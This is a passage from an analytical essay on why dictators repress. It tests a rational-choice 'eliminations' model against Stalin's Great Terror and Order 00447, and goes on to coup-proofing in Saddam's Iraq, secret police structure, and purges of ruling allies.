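A higher revolution threshold should have the same double effect, because it also reduces the number of people the ruler must remove. The 2007 paper is inconsistent on this point. Its main proposition is that repression becomes more attractive as the ruler becomes less secure, but the calculation in its appendix gives the opposite result, which matches the formula for m*. Once the threshold reaches the share of enemies, the ruler can refuse to hold elections and doesn't have to remove anyone, so greater security can end the killing without making the country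 freer.

### Where the assumptions matter

In the model, removing people never creates new enemies, which is doubtful because the victims have families and friends. At an accuracy of 0.7, every 100 removals take out about 21 enemies and 79 innocent people. Removing 100 people at random would take out 10 enemies, so the ruler's advantage is only 11. If the 100 removals turn 11 loyal survivors into enemies, he has gained nothing. At an accuracy of 0.9, the gain disappears at 40 new enemies, and at 0.99 it disappears at 82.

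Backlash therefore weakens the prediction that badly informed rulers will have the most victims, because mass repression is most likely to backfire on them. The risk of backlash would restrain a well-informed ruler much less. Repression could also frighten potential enemies into obedience. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but include neither in the model.

In the model, all enemies are also equally dangerous and able to organise a revolt. In reality, most people who hate a regime never act against it, partly because they don't know how many others would join them. A ruler who can keep them isolated may be safe even if their number far exceeds the threshold. Removing a few hundred organisers may also protect him better than removing a tenth of the population. The argument for mass removal is strongest when the ruler cannot identify the organisers either, or when he expects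 an outside event, such as an invasion, to bring his enemies together.

The police in the model have no interests of their own, but a real policeman who fears punishment for letting an enemy go has good reason to label doubtful cases as enemies. Suppose the police still catch 90% of enemies but now clear only 70% of loyal people. The ruler must then remove 25% of the population instead of 11%. If the police instead catch only 70% of enemies but clear 90% of loyal people, he must remove 13%. False accusations have the larger effect because loyal people outnumber enemies by nine to one. Superiors who punish only leniency therefore increase the number of innocent victims even if every officer is competent. *The Dictator Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) likewise describes a ruler who perpetually receives distorted information.

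In a variant of the eliminations model, the police arrest people at random and convict those they label as enemies. If enemies are a minority and these labels are more accurate than chance, the police should convict fewer than half of the people they arrest. The Soviet secret police executed or imprisoned 85% of those they arrested in 1937, so either the arrests were far from random or the police were not trying to separate enemies from innocent people.

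The ruler in the model also knows α and θ exactly, although he doesn't know who his enemies are. This is hard to reconcile with the dictator's dilemma, since people who hide their opinions conceal how many enemies there are as well as who they are. Police lists are a poor guide to that number. In the example with 90% accuracy, a ruler who took the list at face value would believe that 18% of the population were enemies, when the true figure is 10%.

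A ruler who is unsure of the threshold removes even more people if he fears a revolt more than he minds removing them. With 90% accuracy, he must remove about 5% of the population if the threshold is 0.08 and 11% if it is 0.05. A ruler who thinks either is possible, and who expects to die if he guesses wrong, has reason to prepare for the lower one.

An outside observer cannot measure the threshold either, and usually has to infer it from how secure the ruler seems to have felt. Gregory and colleagues describe Stalin in 1937 as more secure than in 1930, but also list 1937 among his periods of high insecurity. A defender of the model could therefore pick whichever threshold fits the number of victims, as with the size of the selectorate. Sonin accepts that the Soviet evidence is consistent with the model but cannot prove it.

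The share of enemies raises a similar problem. Gregory and colleagues take the ruler's own view of who threatens him as given and do not try to separate real enemies from imagined ones. Suppose two rulers have equally accurate police and the same threshold of 0.05. One believes that 6% of the population are enemies and removes 3%. The other believes that 15% are enemies and removes 18%. Both act rationally on their beliefs, but if their countries are identical, the difference in victims comes entirely from the rulers' characters. Historians have cited the killing of innocent people as a sign that Stalin was deranged. The model shows that a sane ruler could have done the same, but it gives no way to distinguish a sane ruler with many enemies from a paranoid one with few.

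## Stalin's Great Terror as a test

The Great Terror of 1937–38 is an awkward case for any theory that traces cruelty to insecurity, even the eliminations model that Gregory and colleagues designed with Stalin's repressions in mind. By 1937 Stalin had defeated every rival in the Communist Party, and he then killed far more people than he had while those rivals were still active.

### How Stalin ordered the killing

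On 3 July 1937 Stalin sent a secret telegram to the party's regional leaders. According to Paul Gregory in *Lenin's Brain*, it gave 65 regions five days to list the enemies they would shoot and to staff the tribunals, called troikas, that would sentence them. Stalin met Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD (the secret police), fifteen times during the rest of July. Yezhov signed the detailed instructions, Order 00447, on 30 July, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved them as a formality.

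*NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) lists the operation's targets. The first are former kulaks (better-off peasants whom Stalin had dispossessed in the early 1930s) who had gone home after serving their sentences or had escaped. The others include former members of other parties, tsarist officials, veterans of the armies that fought the Bolsheviks, clergy, and criminals down to horse thieves. The police were to shoot the "most active" of these people and send the rest to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each region received a limit for each category, and the limits totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 camp or prison sentences. The operation was to take four months.

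A troika had three members, usually the regional NKVD chief, the local party secretary and a prosecutor. Its job was to approve the sentences the police recommended, not to try cases in any real sense. Under the order, regional chiefs could stay below their limits but needed permission to exceed them. They made a great many requests, and Gregory and colleagues report the results.

| | Executions | Camp or prison | Total |
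|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the order of 30 July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| All approved sentences | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Actual sentences | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

The troikas sent five times as many people to their deaths as the order originally allowed, and twice as many to camps and prisons. The Politburo, which by then meant Stalin, made the operation more lethal as well as larger. Executions were 28% of the original plan but 82% of the increases the Politburo approved. The NKVD approved 300,615 sentences on its own, and it isn't clear whether Yezhov's headquarters or the regional offices authorised them.

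Stalin stopped the operation on 17 November 1938 with a single decree that abolished the troikas and ended the mass arrests. He then let Yezhov take the blame. Under interrogation, Yezhov claimed that he had kept Stalin informed, while his former deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, claimed that Yezhov had deceived the party. Both men were prisoners, so their testimony is weak evidence, but Stalin's own approvals survive in the archives.

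Order 00447 accounts for more than half of the executions in those two years. The encyclopedia article *Great Purge* gives an official total of 681,692 executions and estimates of 700,000 to 1.2 million deaths. Separate operations against Poles, Germans and other national minorities killed about 247,000 people. If these counts are consistent, only about 48,000 other people were executed, including the party leaders and army officers.

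### The party and the army

The elite made up a small share of the dead, but few groups lost such a high proportion of their members. In a secret speech in 1956, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress were later arrested on charges of counter-revolutionary crimes. The police executed 848 of the delegates. These people were much better placed to remove Stalin than ordinary victims were, so their deaths seem easier to explain by his insecurity. But most of them had risen under Stalin, and his last serious opponents had lost their power years earlier.

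McLoughlin and McDermott (2003), in *Stalin's Terror*, speculate that one reason for the Terror, which had more to do with governing than with plots, was that Stalin found his dependence on his own bureaucracy intolerable. He needed officials to carry out his policies, but he thought them lazy, evasive and loyal mainly to each other. In a letter of August 1934 he wanted to "flog" the foreign ministry for its sleepiness, and added: "You can't yawn and sleep when you're in power." By 1937 he was treating incompetence as treason. Any dictator with large plans has to depend on officials, although few have killed so many of them for this reason.

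In June 1937, a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior army commanders to death. Arrests then spread through the officer corps, and three of the country's five marshals died in the purge. Peter Whitewood argues in *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015) that Stalin acted because he felt weak, and did not plan the purge to tighten his hold on the army. In his account, the secret police had reported disloyalty and foreign spies among the officers for years, and by the spring of 1937 Stalin had come to believe that there was a real military conspiracy.

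If Whitewood is right, Stalin did kill his commanders because he feared for his position, but the danger was imaginary. The structural argument would then also have to explain why he thought the danger was real.

### Pressure from the regions

J. Arch Getty, an American historian of the purges, doubts that Stalin followed a plan. He thinks repression developed unevenly out of conflicts inside the party and between Moscow and the provinces, and ended with frightened leaders attacking enemies they could barely define. The requests for higher limits seem to support him. Even before the order existed, the NKVD chief in Western Siberia announced that he could carry out 10,924 executions. Moscow set his limit at 5,000, but by the end of the operation his region had condemned almost 14,000 people to death.

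Regional officials had also asked for higher limits in 1930, when Stalin was deporting the kulaks, and Moscow flatly refused some regions, such as the Urals. That campaign's first target for executions and camp sentences was 60,000, and the police reached 65,000. Moscow could therefore hold the regions close to a target when it wanted to. In 1937 it approved the increases, and Stalin skipped his usual long holiday in the south to supervise. Getty's account may explain why the terror grew so much, but it is less convincing about why it began or why one decree could end it.

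It is still odd that the regions asked for higher targets, since Soviet factory managers bargained for lower ones and the order allowed police chiefs to do less than it specified. Kalyagin and Kozlov, in *Coordination in Political Machinery under Dictatorship*, explain the difference with a model in which officials fear punishment. A dictator often can't tell whether a poor result comes from laziness or local conditions, so he compares officials who do the same job and punishes those with the worst results. Meeting the target therefore matters little, and an official who expects to rank near the bottom has a reason to ask for a higher one even if he has already met it.

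This can become a race. Suppose a ruler plans to punish the ten regional chiefs with the fewest arrests. If every chief increases his arrests by half, the ranking stays the same and no chief is safer, but the number of victims grows by half. Regional NKVD branches did compete in 1937. Officers in Western Siberia "reached ecstasy" when they came second among the regions, and Yezhov replaced the head of the Ukrainian NKVD, who had arrested 160,000 people, with someone more fanatical.

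Confessions also increased the number of arrests. The police needed confessions to meet their targets, and a prisoner under torture usually had to name accomplices. If each prisoner names five new people, one arrest leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125. An officer who ignored the new names risked a charge of protecting enemies.

Kalyagin and Kozlov find a milder version of the same behaviour in modern elections. In Kazakhstan in 2007 the president's party officially won 88% of the vote. They argue that it would have won honestly, and that local officials inflated the result because they feared the consequences of a poor one.

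These incentives come from the structure of a dictatorship, but they act on the ruler's subordinates. The eliminations model depends on a link between the number of victims and the ruler's needs, and these incentives weaken that link. Gregory and colleagues admit that the model doesn't explain why the operation exceeded its first limits by so much. They assume that Stalin encouraged his agents to go over those limits.

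### Crime and social disorder

The order included horse thieves, smugglers and swindlers, who had little chance of overthrowing Stalin. David Shearer, in a chapter of *Stalin's Terror*, explains their inclusion by the history of Soviet policing. Collectivisation and rapid industrialisation had uprooted millions of people, and in the early and middle 1930s the police struggled with repeat offenders, vagrants and even armed gangs. The police had been rounding up and expelling these "socially harmful elements" long before 1937. Paul Hagenloh also treats the mass operations as the most violent stage of these campaigns.

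The order supports this view. It states that criminals had gone unpunished because earlier efforts against them were inadequate, and it relies on records that regional police already held. The routine established by earlier round-ups also helps explain how the NKVD could start work within a week of receiving the order.

Routine policing doesn't explain why Stalin changed the usual penalty from expulsion or a camp sentence to death. Shearer attributes the change to insecurity. He argues that by 1937 Soviet leaders had come to see criminals, political opponents and suspect nationalities as a single danger, the social base for an armed overthrow of the government. On this view, many people would have been listed for reasons of social policing but shot because the leaders feared for the regime. If the leaders only wanted to be rid of criminals, however, these killings had little to do with keeping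 Stalin in power, and the model should not count them.

### What Stalin believed

James Harris argues in *The Great Fear* (2016) that Stalin sincerely misread his situation. His intelligence services looked for conspiracies, had good reason to report finding them, and passed on much bad information, so he believed the Soviet Union was surrounded by enemies and full of their agents. This resembles the dictator's dilemma, except that frightened subordinates exaggerated the danger instead of hiding it.

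The methods of 1937 could only make such errors worse. Yezhov told NKVD officials to "beat, threaten without sorting out". In Kuntsevo, a rural district near Moscow, interrogators charged people with offences as absurd as scattering weeds over a collective farm's field, and combined separate cases into "Trotskyite conspiracies". A leader who read the resulting confessions would have found plots everywhere. But Stalin presided over the system that extracted them, so he bore some responsibility for the bad information.

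Stalin also did not believe that everyone he killed was guilty. In 1937 he told citizens to report anything suspicious, and said that reports were useful even if they were right only 5% of the time. Gregory and colleagues also cite the historian Jörg Baberowski, who says Stalin applied the same figure to the killing of party members. Yezhov told his officials that it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away".

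Such remarks are the best evidence for the model's claim that a ruler may knowingly remove innocent people. They also indicate how Stalin weighed the two possible errors, since a ruler who kills a suspect with a 5% chance of being an enemy must think that missing an enemy is at least 19 times as bad as killing an innocent person. A ruler might well accept that ratio because he expects a missed enemy to kill him, or because he cares nothing for innocent people.

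The economist Mark Harrison argues for the first possibility in *The Rational-Choice Dictator* (2006). He describes a ruler who can make two mistakes, seeing plots that don't exist and missing ones that do. A cautious ruler will prefer the first mistake, and so will look paranoid without being ill. The ruler can't do without trust, but he may do best by switching unpredictably between trust and suspicion, which will make him look capricious. Accounts of Stalin commonly use both descriptions, paranoid and capricious.

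Vincent Barnett had objected that Stalin's actions seem rational only from the point of view of a man already paranoid about his own position and his country's. Harrison replied that an investigation can start from the hypothesis that "Stalin was a rational dictator", but that "Stalin was paranoid" leaves nothing further to investigate, because social science has no explanation for a private state of mind. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to study first, but it doesn't show that Barnett is wrong, since the investigation might still conclude that Stalin's state of mind explains his actions.

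Robert Conquest and Robert Tucker, two of the best-known historians of the period, put Stalin at the centre of the terror. Tucker called him its "director general", and McLoughlin and McDermott conclude that the archives confirm his leading role. But a calculating ruler would have directed the terror as closely as a sadistic one, so showing that Stalin was in charge does little to explain why he did it. Other writers go further and attribute the killings to mental illness or to a violent upbringing in the Caucasus.

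Stalin's treatment of his own circle shows how hard it is to infer his motives from his behaviour. He arrested the wives of several close associates, including that of Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state. Gregory and colleagues interpret this as a test of loyalty, because a man who keeps serving after his wife's arrest is unlikely to rebel. It could equally have been vindictiveness, or both. As a test it was risky, because it gave people who worked close to him a reason to hate him.

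### Was Stalin less secure in 1937?

In 1930 Stalin had only recently won a majority in the Politburo, and it still sometimes overruled him. He wasn't strong enough to kill his opponents in the party, and he had not yet reshaped the secret police to suit himself. By 1937 the Politburo had stopped holding formal meetings, and colleagues called him "master of the house". Yet the police killed far more people when he was more secure. They had shot about 18,000 people in the campaign against the kulaks by May 1930, while Order 00447, issued in 1937, led to almost 387,000 deaths.

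With nothing else changed, the model predicts the opposite, because a more secure ruler needs to remove fewer people. Gregory and colleagues accept that Stalin's control had grown, but argue that two other changes probably outweighed it: the police had become worse at identifying enemies, and Stalin saw more enemies to remove.

There is good evidence for the first change. The NKVD had about 500,000 informants, and 50 million citizens carried passports that recorded their background, so it certainly had more information than in 1930. But the kulaks of 1930 had been easy to recognise by their land and livestock, whereas the 1937 order used vague categories and the police relied on denunciations and torture. Stalin's government also stopped trying to correct mistakes. In 1930 the Politburo had warned against deporting middle-income peasants by mistake, and the police had checked tax documents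 when families complained. During the mass operations, officials showed little interest in the 50,000 to 60,000 complaints that the state prosecutor received each month.

The model fits the share of arrests that led to execution or prison less well. It cannot reproduce the 1937 share of 85%, though it can reproduce the 1930 share of about a third. It does so if, for example, 5% of the people arrested were enemies and the police judged 69% of cases correctly.

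The evidence for a growing number of enemies is weaker. Gregory and colleagues point out that about 60,000 imprisoned kulaks were going free each month, and that they and the returning exiles had good reason to hate Stalin. The 1936 constitution restored the vote to former "class enemies", and in the 1937 census more than half of the population declared themselves religious believers. The approach of war might also have turned such people into allies of an invader. All this was true before the killing began, so this evidence at least doesn't depend on the number of victims. But none of it measures willingness to revolt, and the signs of that were far more alarming in 1930, when the police recorded 13,754 mass demonstrations with about 2.5 million participants. Gregory and colleagues cite nothing comparable for 1937.

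Gregory and colleagues also infer from the rising limits during the operation that Stalin's estimate of the number of enemies must have risen. This reasoning is circular, because it uses the number of victims as evidence for the estimate that is supposed to explain it. They treat his security just as flexibly, counting his suspicion that enemies had infiltrated the party and the police as insecurity even though he firmly controlled both.

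The model can fit almost any number of victims with a small change in the assumed share of enemies. Suppose a revolt succeeds once enemies exceed 5% of the population, and the police are right 90% of the time. If enemies make up 5.02% of the population, the ruler must remove about 0.07% of it. If they make up 5.2%, he must remove about 0.7%. The Soviet Union had roughly 110 million adults, so these results are close to the shares whom the police shot or imprisoned in early 1930 and under Order 00447. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in the share of enemies, which nobody could measure, would account for a more than tenfold increase in repression. Raising the threshold to 10% would not make the model easier to refute, because a defender could put the share of enemies at 10.3% and get about 0.7% again.

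By the same calculation, the mass operations removed 0.7% of the population but reduced the share of enemies only from 5.2% to 5%. It is hard to believe that Stalin's survival depended on so small a change. He may have had a better reason for the operations if the victims included the people most able to organise others, and the order does single out the "most active" members of groups that had once led villages, churches and parties. But this explanation doesn't come from the model, which treats all enemies alike.

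The comparison with 1930 also depends on whether exile counts as removal, as it does in the model. By the end of 1932 Stalin had deported or resettled more than half a million families, probably two million people or more. If they count, the less secure Stalin of the early 1930s removed more people than the more secure Stalin of 1937–38, as the model predicts, though by a different method. The exiles of 1930 could escape or come home, and many did, which is why former kulaks were listed first in the 1937 order. On this reading, many of the people killed in the second campaign were enemies that the first had created. This is a plausible structural explanation of the terror against the peasants, but it relies on the victims' resentment, which the model leaves out.

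An explanation based on Stalin's character instead predicts that a vengeful ruler will kill more people as he becomes more secure, because fewer colleagues can stop him. Executions did rise as Stalin's control grew, and the explanation fits the destruction of the party elite particularly well, since he had lacked the strength to attempt it in 1930. It also agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that torture increases with a ruler's time in office. But it doesn't explain why Stalin deported most kulaks in 1930 instead of shooting them, when he already had the power to kill peasants. Nor does it explain why he abruptly ended the mass operations in November 1938, since his character had presumably not changed.

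Three campaigns by one ruler can't separate these explanations, but comparing regions would provide many more observations. Kalyagin and Kozlov note that the regional limits in Order 00447 had little to do with each region's population. The insecurity account would gain support if the limits followed the number of returned exiles or the places where peasants had rebelled in 1930, and Shearer's account would gain support if they followed crime. Even a clear result would show only where the police expected to find enemies, not whether those people endangered Stalin.

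The records for such a comparison are still incomplete. The Russian society Memorial has long had a searchable database of victims, and Kazakhstan set up a state commission in 2020 that is putting the country's files online. According to *Diabolus ex Machina* (2026), a study of forced migration in Kazakhstan, the commission had digitised about 120,000 of an expected 2.4 million records by March 2026.

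## How protection against coups increases violence

Stalin destroyed his army's high command over a plot that was probably imaginary, but many rulers have had better reasons to fear their officers. These rulers still need an army to defend them against rebels and foreign states. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

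Coup-proofing means arranging the army and police so that they cannot overthrow the ruler. These arrangements target officers, but they also determine who polices the population, how much the police know about it, and what the police would lose if the ruler fell. A state can therefore become more violent even if its ruler only wanted protection from his own generals.

### Saddam Hussein's security system

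Arab states had 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups by 1970. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, found that the regimes in Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia protected themselves with the same five methods. The rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or members of a trusted group, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and each other. They also trained regular officers well and spent heavily on the whole system.

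A coup starts with a small group inside the state, so a few posts matter far more than the rest. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein gave key posts to trusted associates, many from his tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, or his home town, Tikrit. He also married two of his daughters to important officials. The regime found its dependence on Tikritis so embarrassing that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or town.

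Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was too small to control Iraq. Quinlivan estimates that security forces may need 20 members per 1,000 people to keep order during an internal conflict. The al-Bu Nasir made up only 0.1% of Iraqis, so even if all their men aged 20 to 39 had enlisted, they would have provided about 0.14 per 1,000. On the same assumption, Sunni Arabs, a fifth of the population, could have provided about 28. Saddam therefore had to employ many people he did not fully trust.

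Saddam's second army, the Republican Guard, existed to stop disloyal units from reaching the centre of the regime. It didn't need to be able to defeat the regular army, and in 1980 it was little more than one brigade. When the war with Iran went badly, the Guard grew to seven brigades by 1986 and, after a crisis meeting in March 1987, to 28. Saddam's inner circle could not fill 28 brigades, so the Guard took in competent officers and students from many communities, which meant it could threaten him as well as protect him. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting him from the Republican Guard.

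The security agencies multiplied for a similar reason. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, then the regime's only security chief, attempted a coup and almost succeeded. Afterwards, Iraq had many agencies with overlapping tasks. Quinlivan compares this to a market with several sellers and one demanding buyer, because each agency had to keep showing the ruler that it was loyal and active.

Quinlivan argues that training regular officers well helps protect a regime against coups, because skilled officers understand how much force they would need to defeat the second army. They would want more units on their side and more detailed plans, and a larger conspiracy is easier to discover.

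The agencies' crimes also tied them to Saddam, because men who had tortured and killed for him could not expect to change sides after a coup. A journalist reported that when Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, army units near Basra rebelled and much of the Shia south joined them. Rebels attacked captured security men and officials' families, which may have driven some people who were wavering back to the regime. The government responded with massive and indiscriminate violence. Baghdad, where Guard brigades had stayed throughout the war, remained quiet.

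The three regimes used the same methods but differed in how actively they repressed people. Saudi Arabia's rulers used subsidies to keep the tribes in their National Guard loyal. Iraq had oil money too, so wealth alone does not explain the difference. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his study cannot show how often coup-proofing fails.

### Police who know too little

Rival agencies can protect a ruler from each other, but they are bad at watching the population. Greitens calls this the coercive dilemma in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016). Preventing a coup requires several competing agencies with staff from a narrow, trusted group, while preventing a revolt requires one agency with informers throughout society. Because a ruler cannot have both, he builds for whichever threat seems greater when he takes power, and that structure is hard to change later.

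Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, concludes that, surprisingly, rulers who fear the population most will use less violence against it. Competing agencies have little reason to share information, and agents from one small group have few contacts outside it. They discover opposition late and don't know who is behind it, so they hurt more people, as inaccurate police do in the eliminations model. They may also gain professionally from being harsher than their rivals. A single agency with good informers can find organisers early and intimidate or arrest them. In such a system, Greitens writes, "citizens relinquish their privacy, but less often their lives".

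Greitens tested the theory mainly on three anti-communist governments in Cold War Asia, using archives and more than 140 interviews. The table also includes Chile, which she treats more briefly.

| Regime | Security agencies | State violence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | One coordinating bureau after 1955 | Thousands of deaths in the early years, almost no executions in the last two decades |
| Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos | Several, with no coordinator | Rose steadily |
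| South Korea under Park Chung-hee | Several, with no coordinator | Higher than under Chun |
| South Korea under Chun Doo-hwan | One lead agency | Lower than under Park |
| Chile under military rule | Several until 1977, then one | High at first, then lower |

Another possible explanation for the declines in Taiwan and Chile is that the governments had by then killed, jailed or driven out most of their active opponents. South Korea is better evidence, because violence differed between two rulers of the same country. Even there the comparison is imperfect, because soldiers killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju in May 1980, while Chun was taking power.

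Greitens also calculated that Taiwan had one person working in internal security for every 132 inhabitants, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines and one for every 5,090 in Saddam's Iraq. But North Korea had one for every 40, counting informants, and Greitens lists it among the places with the world's worst abuses. Well-informed police make selective repression possible, but it happens only if the ruler prefers it.

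### Loyal agents and stalled careers

A ruler can also reduce the risk of a coup by choosing less competent agents. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A capable adviser can judge which plots are likely to succeed, and so knows when it is worth betraying the ruler.

Suppose 40% of plots would succeed with the adviser's help. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to him, and joining a failed one is worth −20. An adviser who can't tell which plots will succeed expects to lose 8 by joining (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20), so he stays loyal. An adviser who can always tell will join the 40% that succeed. The ruler is therefore safer with the less able adviser, although he will also be worse at detecting enemies.

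In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) asked why such people would want the work. They studied Argentina, where Intelligence Battalion 601 organised the kidnapping, torture and murder of people the military regarded as subversives. Their data cover all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, including 152 who served in the battalion between 1975 and 1983.

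An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he finished at the top of his class and a 9% chance if he finished at the bottom. The army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor grades rarely got the advanced training they needed to rise. Secret police work was exhausting and carried a stigma, so successful officers had little reason to volunteer, but less successful ones could use it to prove their commitment. Scharpf and Gläßel report that many agents gained access to the army's staff college during their service in the battalion.

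This is good evidence that a regime can staff a torture organisation without searching for sadists. Sadism may still have mattered, because the data do not measure personality and more than nine in ten of the worst graduates never joined. The data also do not show whether weak officers were more brutal than able ones would have been in the same job.

Argentina is also a difficult case for Greitens. Every other intelligence agency and army unit had to pass its information to Battalion 601, which Scharpf and Gläßel describe using Greitens's own term, "coordinating authority". Argentine society also had no deep ethnic or religious divisions that would have cut the police off from the population. On her theory, both conditions should have limited the violence, but by the figures she cites, military rule killed 1,280 people a year in Argentina and 18 a year in Brazil. The junta believed that a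 hidden, Soviet-backed enemy was operating throughout society, and coordination helped it search for and kill suspected members.

### Ethnic exclusion and civil war

Saddam's preference for Tikritis left most Iraqis far from power. Philip Roessler argued in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that African rulers have often excluded entire ethnic groups to avoid a coup, even though this makes civil war more likely. When leaders of two groups share control of the army, each knows the other could strike first. The ruler can remove that danger by driving the rival group out of the government and officer corps. Its members may then rebel, but rebels usually start far from the capital and with worse weapons, whereas a coup can succeed overnight.

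Sierra Leone partly followed this pattern. Siaka Stevens, who became prime minister in 1968, purged officers who belonged to the Mende, the largest ethnic group, and then removed the Temne, who had helped him take power. By 1971 he relied mainly on his own group, the Limba, who made up less than 10% of the population. A plot by soldiers and civilians, mostly Mende and Temne, failed in 1974, and Stevens retired peacefully in 1985.

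In *When Ethnic Exclusion Is Good Politics*, Choi (2012) used the careers of 982 leaders between 1946 and 2004 to test whether exclusion helps rulers more generally. Among leaders with small winning coalitions, those who strongly excluded other groups had about an 80% lower risk of losing office at any given time than those who did not. Their risk of irregular removal was 1.3% as high, but a figure this extreme should be treated with caution. Choi also cites a finding by Cederman, Wimmer and Min that excluded groups were about three times as likely as included ones to challenge the state. The effect was stronger for groups that had recently lost power.

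These results suggest that a ruler can gain from a policy that makes war more likely, because the war mostly harms other people. They do not prove that exclusion protects rulers, since a ruler may need to be secure before he can expel a large group from the army.

Coup-proofing can also make civil war harder to prevent. Powell (2017) argues that its effect on civil conflict depends on how much the ruler fears a coup. If he strongly fears one, he will hesitate to send his most trusted forces away from the capital, so rebels elsewhere face weaker opposition. If the government then has to fight those rebels with police who have few contacts in the rebels' group, it will have little ability to tell rebels from civilians.

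### What soldiers can demand

Police can deal with a small opposition, but often only the army can defeat a large and organised one. Svolik argues in *Contracting on Violence* (2013) that this gives officers bargaining power. They can demand money, weapons, control over their own affairs and a say in policy in return for protecting the ruler. The same resources help them if they later try to overthrow him.

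Svolik expects open military intervention to be most likely when the threat from the population is moderate, so that the ruler needs the army but still tries to limit what it gets. If the threat is small, the ruler can keep the army weak. If it is very large, he gives officers so much that they have little to gain from a coup. Intervention followed this pattern when Svolik used economic inequality as a rough measure of the threat.

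Repression can therefore increase the insecurity that led to it. A ruler who calls in the army against protesters may survive the protests, but he then faces stronger officers and has more reason to build rival forces and promote his relatives. If the officers seize power, the new ruler will also have to fear his own soldiers.

### Soldiers who will not fight

These theories mostly treat a coup as the worst thing an army can do to its ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by staying in their barracks while a revolt succeeds. He argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because they might stand aside in this way, since such armies often survive a change of regime intact.

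Suppose an army's position is worth 10 under the ruler and 8 under the opposition, and that the army would lose 3 by fighting. That is more than the 2 it would save, so it stands aside, even if it has no wish to govern. A militia of the ruler's relatives would lose all 10 under the opposition, so it would accept the loss of 3 and fight. The ruler may be safer with the militia, although it is worse at fighting.

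*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argued that a strong external threat makes soldiers more loyal, because after a coup they would have to defeat the same enemy themselves. On Paine's account, a strong threat is not enough, because a competent army will fight for the ruler only if the enemy is radical enough to destroy the whole elite, including the officers. In the example, the army's position under the opposition would then be worth nothing, so the army too would have 10 to save.

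Paine's argument fits Romania in 1989, where the army stopped defending Ceaușescu and outlived his regime. If Paine is right, a ruler also has a reason to want his soldiers to share in his crimes. An officer who has fired on crowds has less to hope for from the opposition, so each massacre may make him more willing to carry out the next. Neither Paine nor Quinlivan shows that rulers order killings for this purpose, but rulers benefit from the effect whether or not they planned it.

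The opposition can weaken this bond by promising to spare officers' lives. Quinlivan thought that, in a country like Iraq, an offer of survival would erode support for the regime more than further threats of destruction would. But the offer works only if officers believe it, and they have the same reasons as a fallen ruler to doubt a promise of immunity.

Some regimes keep their armies loyal by sharing power instead. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels tend to last a long time. Rebel leaders have to delegate control to their commanders during the war, and the trust that develops makes later bargains between them more credible. A ruler who took office without such a war cannot easily build the same trust.

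### Whether rival forces prevent coups

Building armed rivals to the regular army, which political scientists call counterbalancing, seems to help rulers survive a coup attempt. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used case studies and data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that attempts were less likely to succeed where presidential guards, militarised police or militias counterbalanced the army. But creating such forces angers regular officers and can provoke new attempts. Counterbalancing can also turn a coup into a civil war, because the rival forces have reason to keep fighting.

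Evidence from the Middle East and North Africa is less encouraging for rulers. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that even long-serving rulers still faced a high risk of falling to one. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior or lower-ranking officers are plotting it. A ruler who fears both needs several kinds of protection and cannot be sure that any of them will work.

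Syria came close to the kind of war De Bruin describes. In early 1984, President Hafez al-Assad, who was recovering from an illness, suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded four brigades, the largest force in Damascus. Assad brought other special units into the city, and the two sides faced off for more than a month until Rifaat gave way and later went into exile. The rival units had stopped a probable coup, but there was no battle only because Rifaat chose not to fight in the middle of the capital.

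## When rulers purge their own allies

Rifaat al-Assad was dangerous because his brother Hafez had trusted him with so many troops. Hafez also removed high-ranking officers loyal to Rifaat. This was a purge, the removal of members of the ruling elite by dismissal, exile, prison or execution. Fear alone does not explain purges very well, because the allies a ruler has most reason to fear are also the ones best able to resist. Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and in 1971 Amin overthrew him.

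### Why neither side can promise restraint

A ruler and his allies might all be better off if he left them in their posts and they left him in power. But neither side can trust the other's promise to do so, because no court can punish a dictator who arrests his defence minister or a general who has just seized the palace. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Svolik's account, allies can hold a ruler to a bargain only by threatening a coup. He therefore has a reason to weaken them until they can't carry one out, and they have a reason to act while they still can.

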